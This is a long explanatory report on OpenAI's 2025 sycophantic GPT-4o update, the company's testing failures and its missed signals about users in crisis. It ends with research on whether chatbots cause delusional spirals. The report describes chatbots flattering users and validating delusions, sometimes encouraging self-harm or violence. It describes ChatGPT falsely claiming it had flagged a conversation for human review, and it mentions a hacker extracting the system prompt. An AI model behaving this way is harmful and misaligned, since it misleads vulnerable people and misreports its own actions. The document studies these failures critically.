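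The original system prompt may have made HH worse. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, wrote on X that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects, according to Georgetown Law. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator said he had tricked the model into revealing the text. In his version, reported by Fortune (2025), the prompt included instructions to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe", though the exact wording relies on his post. OpenAI rewrote the prompt but still replaced the model, so the prompt can't have been the whole problem.

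That Monday the teams responsible for ChatGPT gathered in an improvised war room at the company's Mission Bay offices in San Francisco. Turley remembered thinking that they needed to solve the problem "frickin' quickly". The teams reviewed what had gone into HH and concluded that its training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Schechner and colleagues report that OpenAI declared a "code orange", an internal alert, over sycophancy that spring and put more resources into the problem.

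### Why the test failed

The A/B test measured whether people liked HH, not whether it gave them sound advice, and a larger sample would only have made that measurement more precise. The test was also too similar to the training, because OpenAI had rewarded HH for earning thumbs-up clicks and then counted thumbs-up clicks when choosing a winner. If the model had learned to earn approval by flattering people, flattery would also have raised its score in the test. The testers were valuable because they applied a different standard.

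Averages also hide rare harms. If a new version slightly pleases 600 of every 1,000 users and seriously misleads one (these numbers are invented), its average rating will go up. OpenAI's work with MIT had already shown that an average can hide a small group of heavy users.

Kelsey Piper, a senior writer at Vox quoted by Nolan, suggested another explanation. She compared the update to New Coke, a sweeter drink that Coca-Cola launched in 1985 after it did well in taste tests, but that customers rejected. Piper argued that a flattering answer probably wins a single comparison, but that people hate constant flattery. Her theory fits the side-by-side choices well but the return rates less well, because people who had HH in the A/B test came back more often.

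Most users may have continued to like HH. The Times says that OpenAI's "most vocal users" hated it, but neither people who complain on X nor a team of model designers is a random sample of users. Neither of OpenAI's posts gives usage figures for the days when everyone had the update. Lambert wonders whether HH was a better assistant for most tasks and failed mainly in debate and personal reflection. If so, the A/B test was right about the average user, and OpenAI withdrew the model even though most users liked it, because user approval was the wrong standard.

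The company could also have tested Model Behavior's complaint instead of choosing between numbers and instinct. Staff could have given each candidate model several hundred messages containing poor plans or false beliefs and counted how often it endorsed them. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, and OpenAI was already working on its own. Waiting for OpenAI's evaluation would have delayed some improvements in science and coding, but that seems a small drawback given that 500 million people were using the product every week.

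Some well-regarded people in AI thought OpenAI had made ChatGPT flattering on purpose and backed down only because of the reaction. Lambert disagrees and calls the episode a training and evaluation error. Leading specialists who train models' behaviour at several companies told him that keeping users engaged wasn't remotely their concern. He also notes that longer use costs OpenAI money.

His account of the trainers' motives may be correct, but it leaves out the choice between finished versions. Engineers can try in good faith to make a model more helpful and produce several candidates, some more flattering than others. If managers then favour the one that brings the most users back, they can end up choosing a more flattering model without anyone having asked for one. The Times's reporting on return rates and the Journal's on dashboards indicate that the product side of OpenAI cared about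 such figures. This is evidence of an incentive, but it falls well short of showing that anyone at OpenAI knowingly chose a sycophantic model to increase use.

### Why the restored version was still sycophantic

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG, the March version OpenAI restored, was one of the updates Altman had called too sycophantic. Restoring it removed the April changes, including the new thumbs-up signal, but did not undo the earlier training on side-by-side choices. According to the Journal, engineers had used that training since before GPT-4o's release and continued to use it in the model's updates. Altman received the puzzling emails in March, before the April update, HH, so HH could not have caused them.

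OpenAI could have returned to an older version, but GG was better at maths, science and coding, and the company didn't want to lose those gains. A model's personality and its maths ability depend on the same set of numbers, so engineers can't take one from the older version and the other from GG. To combine them, they would have had to train a new model, which takes longer than a weekend. In the meantime, they could adjust the system prompt, although written instructions may not fully override behaviour learned in training.

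Sources disagree about which version OpenAI restored. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies it as the version dated 20 November 2024, which would mean OpenAI had undone the March update too. The Times's account is more convincing because its reporters interviewed staff and give the version's internal name, and because OpenAI wrote that it had gone back to "the previous GPT‑4o version". The November date may come from OpenAI's labels for the versions it offers to software developers, which do not cover every change to ChatGPT.

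### The two post-mortems

OpenAI published its first explanation on 29 April, while the rollback was finishing. It wrote that it had meant to make ChatGPT's default personality more intuitive but had relied too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, to steer the model away from sycophancy through training and system prompts, and to let more people try new versions before release. It also planned to offer a choice of personalities, reasoning that one default could not suit 500 million people. OpenAI did not mention in the post that testers had expressed doubts.

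The longer post of 2 May did, and it named the causes more precisely. Besides the thumbs-up signal, it discussed memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on facts from a user's earlier conversations. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so generally. Lambert explains that this is difficult to check because a tester who opens a new conversation has no history with the chatbot, so the company would have to invent users with long and varied histories. Joanne Jang, then head of Model Behavior, said in a public question-and-answer session on Reddit that OpenAI "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used people's feedback.

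The most damaging admission was that OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its own rules prohibited it. The Model Spec said that ChatGPT should act as a "firm sounding board" for ideas and not as a "sponge that doles out praise". OpenAI had written down what it wanted without checking whether HH complied. In the May post it undertook to change its launch reviews in several ways:

- Staff would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. Problems with personality, reliability, deception or hallucination (the invention of facts) could block a release, even if the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results were good.
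- Sycophancy evaluations would become part of the launch process, and OpenAI would improve its other offline tests and A/B tests.
- Expert testers' impressions would count for more in the final decision.
- Some updates would go first to volunteers in an "alpha" phase.
- The company would announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

The first of these deals most directly with what happened to HH, because testers' doubts could now stop a release. But OpenAI did not give the testers a veto or say who would settle a disagreement between them and the product team. The alpha phase is less likely to protect vulnerable people. Volunteers are likely to be enthusiasts who would notice an irritating change of tone, and few would be in a crisis. The earlier promise to favour long-term satisfaction has a similar weakness, since someone in a delusional spiral may be very satisfied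 for weeks.

OpenAI also acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" much more than a year before, and that this use had not been a primary focus of its safety work. It said this use would become a more meaningful part of that work. Three months later, Georgetown Law observed that the company had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

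OpenAI did not promise in either post to stop training models on what users liked. It later told the Journal that it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from becoming too powerful, and in December 2025 Altman instructed staff to make "better use of user signals".

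## How did OpenAI learn of users in crisis, and what did its systems miss?

OpenAI withdrew HH because users complained about it. People in delusional spirals had little reason to complain, since many believed they were having the most important conversations of their lives. The first reports about them to reach the company looked like praise for ChatGPT.

### The March emails

In March 2025, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received puzzling emails from users who said that ChatGPT understood them better than any person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman forwarded the emails to a few lieutenants and asked them to investigate, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Kwon told the reporters that this got the matter "on our radar as something we should be paying attention to".

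The Times doesn't report how many emails arrived, what the inquiry found or whether anyone wrote back. Replying would have been easy because the senders had supplied an address, and some of them may have been in crisis at the time.

People who email a chief executive are also an unusual sample of users. Someone who thinks he has made a world-changing discovery may well write to the person in charge, but a suicidal user doesn't have that reason to. Adam Raine was discussing suicide with ChatGPT that month, and nothing in the emails, as the Times describes them, would have led OpenAI's staff to him.

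Other messages never reached OpenAI. Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, describes a man who died in April believing that he was messaging the company's executives through ChatGPT, which could not pass the messages on. The blog post *Chatbot Psychosis* (2025) reproduces the passage from Adler's newsletter. The details match those of Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old with bipolar and schizoaffective disorders whom police shot dead. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) summarises Rolling Stone's reporting that Taylor had come to believe OpenAI had murdered a conscious being inside its software.

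### The spring "code orange"

Schechner and colleagues give neither an exact date for that spring's "code orange" over sycophancy nor the name of the person who declared it. The war room of 28 April would have been a natural occasion, but that is a guess. (OpenAI used the same label in October for a different emergency, its competition with other AI companies.)

The alert was about the model's behaviour, as was OpenAI's main conclusion from the HH episode, that it needed its sycophancy tests sooner. OpenAI can use such tests to keep the next bad version from the public, but not to find a person who is already two weeks into a conversation with the current one.

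OpenAI nevertheless warned in its post of 2 May that behaviour like HH's could raise safety concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour.

### What colleagues and reporters brought in

In June, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave an internal presentation on his team's efforts to make ChatGPT safe for vulnerable users. He told the Times that employees afterwards wrote to him on Slack or came up to him at lunch to say how much the work mattered. Some described the difficult experiences of relatives or friends and offered to help.

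This is Heidecke's own recollection, and it doesn't establish whether the relatives had used ChatGPT. The employees may have been describing mental illness unrelated to the chatbot. But if some of the stories involved ChatGPT, OpenAI's staff already knew of cases in their own families and told the safety team about them only after its head gave a talk.

Reporters gave OpenAI more detailed evidence. When Rolling Stone asked about Taylor's death, OpenAI replied that it was trying to understand and reduce the ways ChatGPT might unintentionally reinforce "existing, negative behavior". The Times found Allan Brooks through a comment he posted on Reddit, obtained his entire ChatGPT history and, with his permission, sent parts of it to OpenAI before publishing an article in August. DT Next reprinted the article as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*.

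OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the company was "focused on getting scenarios like role play right". But role play describes only the chatbot's side of the conversation. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who read parts of the transcript, compares chatbots to improvising actors who keep adding to a scene. Brooks was serious enough to phone the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and insist that the person who answered write down his message.

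The week the article appeared, OpenAI announced that it would make ChatGPT better at detecting distress. The reporters' questions may have sped up the announcement, but they can't have prompted the work, because Heidecke had presented his team's plans in June.

OpenAI gradually learned that it had a problem from the MIT study, the HH episode, emails and users' posts online. Altman wrote on X that serious problems could arise for "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". Mental health professionals told the Times that this might understate the risk, because studies suggest that between 5% and 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. Most of those people will never have a crisis with a chatbot, however, so the two statements are about different things. To estimate how many would, OpenAI had to examine users' conversations with ChatGPT. Heidecke's team analysed the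 sample behind the company's published estimates only after GPT-5 came out in August.

OpenAI's staff could miss a user in crisis by not checking the conversations, not responding to a warning from their own software, or not passing on a report. The evidence for each is different.

### Not looking

In early 2025, OpenAI's investigations team searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law required, child exploitation material. It did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report this without attributing it to any particular employee, but OpenAI's later decision to begin such searches supports it.

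Like the safety tests for HH, the team's searches targeted people who misuse ChatGPT, so they would miss a man who thinks he is saving the internet.

Privacy was a reason to leave these conversations alone, since searching them means that software goes through people's most private messages and an employee eventually has to read some. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* begins with a woman called Sarah who felt that she read people's diaries for a living. The article describes a "tiny group" that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages, though it may be describing a later period. But a search can begin without a human reader, as the use of OpenAI's classifiers in the MIT study had shown.

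Brooks's conversation suggests what a search could have found. On 6 May, four days after OpenAI's post about sycophancy and mental health, he asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. By midnight, eight hours later, he was asking whether he sounded delusional, and ChatGPT replied that he was "not even remotely crazy".

Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT lasted 300 hours over 21 days, an average of more than 14 hours a day. In over 5,000 exchanges, he wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million. He asked it for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time it reassured him. These figures come from the exported chat history, so they don't depend on his memory.

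A search for distress might still have missed him, because he was excited for most of the three weeks. ChatGPT detected that he was in trouble only after the illusion had collapsed, when he wrote that the experience had made his "mental health 2000x worse". It then suggested seeing a mental health professional and gave him a suicide hotline number.

Even specialists disagreed about Brooks's condition. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of his conversation, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features. The therapist he began seeing in July did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. This may be partly because Vasan was reading what he wrote in May, while the therapist met him after he had recovered. A classifier that judges one message at a time would have much less information than either of them.

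The time Brooks spent on ChatGPT was a simpler clue, and OpenAI could have measured it without reading his messages. Andrea Vallone, who led safety research at OpenAI, told the Times that the company wanted people to return to ChatGPT regularly but not to use it for hours on end, as Brooks did. A search for long sessions would also find programmers and novelists, so OpenAI could only have used it to choose which conversations to examine more closely.

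OpenAI had a tool for taking that closer look, the classifiers from the MIT study. Adler read the transcript with Brooks's permission, ran ChatGPT's messages through the classifiers, and published his analysis in October 2025. The classifiers marked more than 85% of the messages as showing "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% as affirming his uniqueness, according to Landymore in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*.

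Landymore doesn't state how many messages Adler tested, but even 100 chosen at random would put the 85% figure within about 7 percentage points of the true one. The lack of a comparable figure for ordinary users, which Landymore also doesn't give, matters more. A chatbot that helps someone cook dinner will probably agree with most of what they write, so a high rate of agreement may be common. Affirming the user's uniqueness in nine messages out of ten is harder to dismiss, since helping someone cook rarely calls for it.

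Adler told Fortune that OpenAI's classifiers could have detected the excessive validation, but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". His test supports the first claim better than the second, because he ran the classifiers himself, months after the conversation had ended, and no published evidence shows that OpenAI ran them on it in May. Landymore's impression is that the company wasn't using them at all. If that is right, OpenAI had built and published a suitable tool but wasn't using it on its own product, so there was no signal for its staff to ignore.

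### Detecting without acting

The main evidence that OpenAI's software detected danger but no adequate response followed is an allegation. Matthew and Maria Raine, Adam's parents, sued the company in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. They allege that its monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by their son, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They also allege that OpenAI could stop dangerous conversations, direct users to help and send messages to a human reviewer, but never stopped Adam's conversations.

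This can be true even though the Times reported that OpenAI wasn't searching for self-harm. A moderation classifier typically scores each message as it arrives, estimating how likely it is to concern a subject such as self-harm. The score has no effect unless engineers choose a threshold and attach an action to it, such as blocking the reply, displaying a crisis line or alerting an employee. Otherwise the score stays in a database, and investigators looking for fraud have no reason to check it.

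The Raines therefore claim that OpenAI recorded the danger but had no rule that would end the conversation or bring in a person. ChatGPT did suggest a crisis line to Adam. It is not publicly known whether the scores prompted those suggestions or the model had learned to make them in training.

The parents say OpenAI used its technology to block requests for copyrighted material. If so, the company was able to interrupt a conversation, but that doesn't mean interrupting would have been the right response to a suicidal teenager. Suddenly cutting off a person in despair could do far more harm than refusing someone song lyrics, because that person may have nobody else to talk to at that moment.

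False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose, for illustration, that one conversation in 1,000 involves a real risk of suicide, and that a classifier catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it would correctly flag 900 and wrongly flag 9,990, such as those of students writing about *Romeo and Juliet*. Only about 8% of its warnings would be correct, so a company might reasonably hesitate to send every warning to an employee, let alone to a user's family.

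This is a weaker excuse for ignoring 200 flags about one person. A novelist could also set off 200, but an employee could tell a novelist from a boy in danger within minutes. OpenAI could have counted the flags on each account and had staff review the accounts with the most flags first, without reading every flagged message.

In their complaint, the Raines count 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT, roughly six times as many as the system allegedly flagged in their son's messages. That count may include suggestions to call a suicide hotline. The parents also allege that the chatbot was discussing suicide methods with Adam by January 2025, but the Times reports that his conversations about suicide began in March. If their date is right, OpenAI had about three months to notice.

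On the day the Raines sued, an OpenAI spokesperson offered the family sympathy and said the company was reviewing the filing. OpenAI also published a post that day about safeguards it hoped to improve, including how it blocked content. The post is not an admission that the Raines' account is correct. OpenAI's moderation logs would show when the system flagged Adam's messages and what, if anything, it did next.

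Taylor's last conversation with ChatGPT, on 25 April, may be another example, and it doesn't depend on a lawsuit. He told the chatbot that he meant to provoke the police into shooting him. According to Nolan's summary of the Rolling Stone report, its first replies appeared to encourage his anger, but then its safety filters took effect and it urged him to get help. The filters acted late and changed only the chatbot's replies. Taylor's father called the police that day, hoping they would take Taylor for a psychiatric evaluation.

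### Receiving reports without passing them on

Brooks came out of his delusion at the end of May with the help of Gemini, the Google chatbot he used for work. He described his discoveries to it from scratch, and it put the chance that they were real at close to zero. He then confronted ChatGPT and told it that OpenAI needed to know immediately.

ChatGPT answered that it was "going to escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". Brooks was suspicious and asked whether this was true. ChatGPT replied that his expressions of distress automatically triggered an internal flag, and that it had also triggered one manually. When he asked for an update a few hours later, it told him the conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident".

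ChatGPT could not send a conversation for human review. It also could not detect whether an automatic system had flagged one, so even that part of its answer had no basis. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years and knew how these systems operated, but the messages were so insistent that he asked the company whether it had added the feature since he left. OpenAI confirmed that it had not.

The invented reports could themselves do harm, because a user who believes that help is on its way has no reason to contact anyone else. A language model produces text that suits the conversation, and such an assurance suits a request for help. Brooks kept asking for proof and eventually wrote to OpenAI's support team himself. Other users may have believed the chatbot and never written to support, in which case OpenAI's support records would not include them.

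Brooks's message to OpenAI's support team was clear. *Chatbot Psychosis* reproduces Adler's account, in which Brooks wrote that he wanted to "formally report a deeply troubling experience" that had had a severe psychological impact on him, and that he was afraid other people might not get away in time. He said ChatGPT had told him the fate of the world was in his hands and had urged him to contact the National Security Agency. He offered complete transcripts.

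After an exchange with an automated screening system, he received instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him and its stored memories about him. He asked whether anyone had read his email, called it "a serious report of psychological harm" and asked for it to go to the Trust & Safety or legal team. The next reply was a standard text about chatbots' factual errors that encouraged him to give bad answers a thumbs-down, which is a poor way to report three weeks of delusion.

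Brooks eventually received a reply that seemed to come from a person. The agent told him that his experience went beyond ordinary errors and revealed "a critical failure in the safeguards we aim to implement in our systems". The published accounts don't mention anyone from OpenAI's safety teams contacting him afterwards or asking for the transcripts he had offered.

The emails are good evidence of how OpenAI answered Brooks, but not of what its staff did internally. An agent could have forwarded the case without telling him. Adler told Fortune that the human safety nets "really seem not to have worked as intended", and he recommends that AI companies staff their support teams properly.

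OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and can't have an expert read every message first, so it's reasonable to use an automated screener. But Brooks used the words "psychological harm" in his email and named the team he wanted to reach. Even a simple rule that searched for such phrases could have moved his email to the front of the queue.

When Fortune asked about Adler's findings, OpenAI replied that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that it had since improved how the chatbot responded to people in distress. The statement that Nolan quotes covers only changes to the chatbot, involving professional help, stronger safeguards and reminders to take breaks. It doesn't address the support team, which had answered a clear written report with advice about settings.

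## Did the chatbot cause the harm?

OpenAI's failure to notice users in crisis matters most if ChatGPT was making them worse. ChatGPT may have made healthy people ill, or worsened the condition of people who were already ill or close to it. It may also be that people who were falling ill anyway happened to be using the world's most popular chatbot. Each explanation could be right for some users, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

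OpenAI has mostly talked about vulnerable people. Altman's phrase "users in mentally fragile states" implies that these users were fragile before they used the chatbot. On a podcast in May 2025, he said the company was struggling to find safeguards that worked for users "on the edge of a psychotic break", according to The Independent.

The clinicians estimate that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. If ChatGPT's weekly users resemble the general population, that would be 40 to 120 million of them. Many of these people have no diagnosis and wouldn't think of themselves as fragile. A user with no psychiatric history may therefore still have been vulnerable, which makes it hard to show that a chatbot made a healthy person ill.

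### How many users would have become ill anyway?

Many of ChatGPT's users would develop psychosis even if it had no effect on anyone. Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, combined studies of people aged 18 to 64 and estimated 26.6 new cases a year for every 100,000 people. For 800 million users, that gives

800,000,000 × 26.6 / 100,000 ≈ 213,000 first episodes a year,

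or about 4,100 a week. The estimate's 95% confidence interval runs from 176,000 to 254,000. The real uncertainty is larger, because rates varied a lot between places and about four-fifths of the studies came from Europe, while people use ChatGPT all over the world.

The Human Line Project's 300 cases equal about one in 700 of the first episodes of psychosis expected among ChatGPT users by coincidence in a year. A reporter looking for people who became psychotic while using ChatGPT could find plenty even if the chatbot were harmless. The number of known cases therefore can't show that ChatGPT raised the rate of psychosis.

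It also can't show that ChatGPT didn't raise the rate of psychosis. A 1% increase would mean about 2,100 more people becoming psychotic every year, several times the number in any published tally. Nobody would notice that increase in national statistics, because the estimate of the normal rate is uncertain by nearly a fifth in each direction.

Coincidence also doesn't explain why people believed what they did. Brooks developed his formula with ChatGPT over three weeks, and the chatbot supplied much of the detail. A sceptic could answer that delusions have always drawn on technology, so an illness may take its subject from a chatbot that didn't cause it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 1919 description of patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them through invisible wires. Unlike that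 machine, ChatGPT really did reply, and its replies agreed with the user.

The timing of the crises is weaker evidence that ChatGPT caused them than it seems. Many followed weeks of heavy use, but mania makes people sleep less and talk more, so it could lead to 14-hour sessions as well as result from them.

The background rate may also be the wrong comparison for someone like Brooks, because Jongsma and colleagues counted diagnosed psychotic disorders and his therapist did not think he was psychotic. Psychiatrists define a delusion as a belief that does not change when evidence contradicts it, but Brooks gave up his belief soon after Gemini told him it was almost certainly wrong. Nobody has measured how many people would normally spend three weeks convinced of an imaginary discovery, so there is no background rate to compare his case with.

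### Could flattery mislead a perfectly rational user?

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a chatbot's sycophancy alone could cause a delusional spiral in someone who reasons flawlessly. It simulates a "Bayesian" user, who assigns each belief a probability and revises it by the right amount after every new piece of evidence.

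The conversation is about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. The correct answer is yes, but the user starts out undecided, at 50%. Each round has four steps:

1. The user gives an opinion, chosen at random according to her current confidence. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts about the question. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards the right answer and a 2/5 chance of pointing towards the wrong one.
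3. The chatbot tells her one fact, which may be false.
4. The user revises her confidence, and the next round begins.

The simulation represents sycophancy as π, the probability that the chatbot chooses a reply to please the simulated user. An impartial reply truthfully reports one of the two facts, picked at random. A sycophantic reply is whatever statement, true or invented, would most strengthen the opinion she has just given. The program isn't designed to lead her to either answer, so any spiral arises from the exchange itself. At first, she assumes that every reply is impartial.

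The researchers counted a spiral as catastrophic if the user became at least 99% sure of the wrong answer within 100 rounds. They ran 10,000 conversations for each value of π, in steps of 0.1. With no sycophancy (π = 0), catastrophic spirals were very rare. They were significantly more common even at π = 0.1, and at π = 1 half of the users had one. At π = 1 the replies no longer depended on the facts, so users became certain of whichever answer they had first leaned towards.

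Some of this effect might come from false statements, whether or not they flatter the user. To check, Chandra and colleagues simulated a chatbot that made random claims as often as the sycophantic one flattered. It also caused spirals, but fewer than the sycophantic chatbot at every rate above zero. Random errors can push users either way, whereas flattery strengthens the opinion they already hold.

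When the sycophantic chatbot could report only true facts, spirals became less common but were still significantly more frequent than with an impartial chatbot, again at π = 0.1 and above.

True facts can mislead a rational person, as a small example with the same probabilities shows. Suppose a man thinks he may have discovered an important formula, but he hasn't. Every day a chatbot finds two true pieces of evidence about the formula and shows him one. Each piece has a 60% chance of being encouraging if the formula is right and a 40% chance if it is wrong. The man starts out thinking the formula has a 50% chance of being right, and he believes the chatbot picks which piece to show him at random. Each encouraging piece therefore multiplies his odds of being right by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each discouraging one divides them by 1.5.

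A chatbot that picked at random would show him about 10 encouraging and 15 discouraging items in 25 days. A chatbot that showed him an encouraging item whenever it had one would show him a discouraging item only when both items were discouraging, which happens on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of days, or 9 days out of 25.

| How the chatbot chooses | What the man assumes | Encouraging items | Discouraging items | His final confidence that he is right |
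|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | It chooses at random | 10 | 15 | 12% |
| Encouraging if possible | It chooses at random | 16 | 9 | 94% |
| Encouraging if possible | It shows good news if it can | 16 | 9 | 5% |

He sees the same true evidence in the last two rows. If he knows how the chatbot chooses, he gives little weight to good news, which he would see on 64% of days even if he were wrong. He gives much more weight to bad news, because it means the chatbot had nothing encouraging to show him.

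The man in the last row knows the chatbot's exact rule, so his case doesn't show that a warning would solve the problem. Chandra and colleagues' warned user knows only that the chatbot may flatter her, and she has to work out how often from its replies. A series of agreeable facts could mean that the chatbot is sycophantic or that she is right, and she can't fully tell which.

The warning made catastrophic spirals much rarer, but they were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. They began to decline from 0.6, because constant flattery is easier to recognise. The paper cites an estimate of 50% to 70% for leading models, so real chatbots may be close to the level at which users start to notice the flattery. Combining the warning with truthful replies didn't eliminate the effect either. The truthful flatterer misled warned users more often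 than the one that could lie, probably because selected facts look more like ordinary evidence.

Brooks had suspicions too, but he raised them with ChatGPT, the source he doubted. He recovered after consulting a different source, which the simulated user can't do.

The simulation shows that sycophancy can produce spirals under its rules, but it involved no real people, so it can't show how often people reason this way or whether this is what happened to Brooks. The simulated user starts at 50% confidence, which is reasonable for an open question but not for whether one is living in a simulation. Chandra and colleagues report that users who start out more confident in the truth spiral less often, though sycophancy still makes spirals more common.

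They also describe the ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot. This seems too strong, since real people get bored, distrust computers and cling to their old opinions, all of which would protect them. The model also leaves out lack of sleep, drugs and mental illness, so it can't measure how much each contributes. Its main value is in ruling out the inference that anyone who falls into a delusional spiral must have been ill or foolish to begin with.

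### What 19 users' chat logs contain

Moore and colleagues analysed the Stanford chat logs, which record what chatbots wrote to 19 people who reported psychological harm. Some users answered a survey that the researchers advertised between September 2025 and January 2026, and others came through the Human Line Project. Journalists referred some of them after investigating their stories. The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions.

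Team members read samples of the logs and drew up 28 labels, such as "the chatbot claims to be sentient" or "the user expresses suicidal thoughts". They then had a Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, read every message along with the three before it and score how well each label fitted. In a hand check of 560 messages, the model agreed with the majority of human readers 77.9% of the time. Corrected for chance, its agreement was 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect, close to the 0.61 between the human readers. For the label covering false claims about the chatbot's abilities, it was only 0.08, so findings that depend on that label deserve little weight.

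Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots implied they were sentient in 21.2% of theirs, and attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5%. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too within its next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim sentience. After a romantic message from either side, the conversation lasted more than twice as long on average. The most attached users may have been both more romantic and more talkative, so this doesn't prove that romance kept people talking.

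The researchers checked every message about suicide or violence themselves and found 69 in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of these cases, but encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%. It discouraged violence in only 16.7% of the 82 cases where messages were about violence. The paper gives two figures for how often the chatbot encouraged violence, 17% and 33%. It also gives two figures for the share of the chatbots' messages that were sycophantic, "more than 70%" and "more than 80%", so neither number should be treated as precise.

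Even the lower sycophancy figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because it includes messages that restate what the user has said to show understanding, as a good therapist might. These made up 36.3% of all the chatbots' messages. More importantly, the figures, like Adler's for Brooks, lack a comparison with people who came to no harm. If ordinary users receive just as much praise, the difference between the two groups must lie in the users or in how long they talk. GPT-4o's 81% share of the conversations is also hard to interpret, because it was ChatGPT's default model for more than a year.

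The logs indicate that the chatbots helped build users' delusions, whatever condition the users were in beforehand. One user began by writing fiction with a chatbot and ended up believing that it was a sentient version of one of the characters. Moore and colleagues couldn't determine the users' prior condition because they had no medical diagnoses.

### What doctors have recorded

Medical records can supply some of that missing history. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 patients who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. Among patients diagnosed with a psychotic disorder, they found 28 whose chatbot use appeared to have worsened their psychosis. They sorted these patients by the chatbot's role.

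| Chatbot's role | Meaning | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Amplifier | It worsened existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas | 18 |
| Object | The patient had delusions about the AI itself | 6 |
| Catalyst | It set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person | 3 |
| Co-author | It developed a harmful story with the patient | 0 |
| None of these | – | 1 |

The table supports the view that chatbots mostly worsen illness that has already begun. Seventeen of the 28 patients (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 patients who had used chatbots for neutral purposes such as finding recipes. Chatbot use may therefore be especially risky early in psychosis. But doctors may also ask newly ill patients more about their recent lives, and so hear about chatbots more often.

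Bergson and colleagues note that 24 of the 28 cases were recorded after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. Most cases would probably have fallen in that period whichever model people were using, because it made up more than half of the study and ChatGPT gained a great many users during it. The 28 patients are 0.013% of those whose notes the researchers searched. That figure covers only psychiatric patients and depends on someone having written about the chatbot, so it doesn't measure the risk to a typical user.

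The Danish study of psychiatric notes has the same weakness. Its 38 patients came from nearly 54,000, and Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, called them "the tip of the iceberg" in Aarhus University's *New research*. He thinks chatbots contribute significantly to strengthening grandiose and paranoid delusions, but the researchers stress that their study does not document a direct causal link. Some of the patients used chatbots in ways that may have helped them, such as to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

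In some cases, several causes may have combined. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice, although drugs had set off the episode. Becker's Behavioral Health mentions a restless healthcare worker on ADHD medication who became convinced, after two nights of chatbot use, that her dead brother was communicating with her. The New York accountant also took ketamine, which can cause hallucinations and a sense of unreality. According to Chandra and colleagues, he increased his intake on the chatbot's advice. The ketamine may have contributed to his belief that the world was false, and if so, the chatbot's advice to take more may have contributed too.

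People at risk of psychosis also use chatbots differently. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) surveyed Americans aged 18 to 25 in July 2025. Of the 846 who had used AI chatbots, 241 scored above a common threshold for psychosis risk. In this group, 22% used chatbots several times a day, compared with 10% of the others; 46% regarded one as a therapist, compared with 22% of the others; and 18% reported discovering hidden truths through AI, compared with 4% of the others.

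The questions themselves produce part of that last difference, because a questionnaire that detects unusual beliefs will pick out people who have unusual beliefs about AI. A survey taken at one moment also can't show whether the symptoms or the heavy use came first. But the people most at risk seem to be the ones who rely on chatbots most, which makes pure coincidence less plausible.

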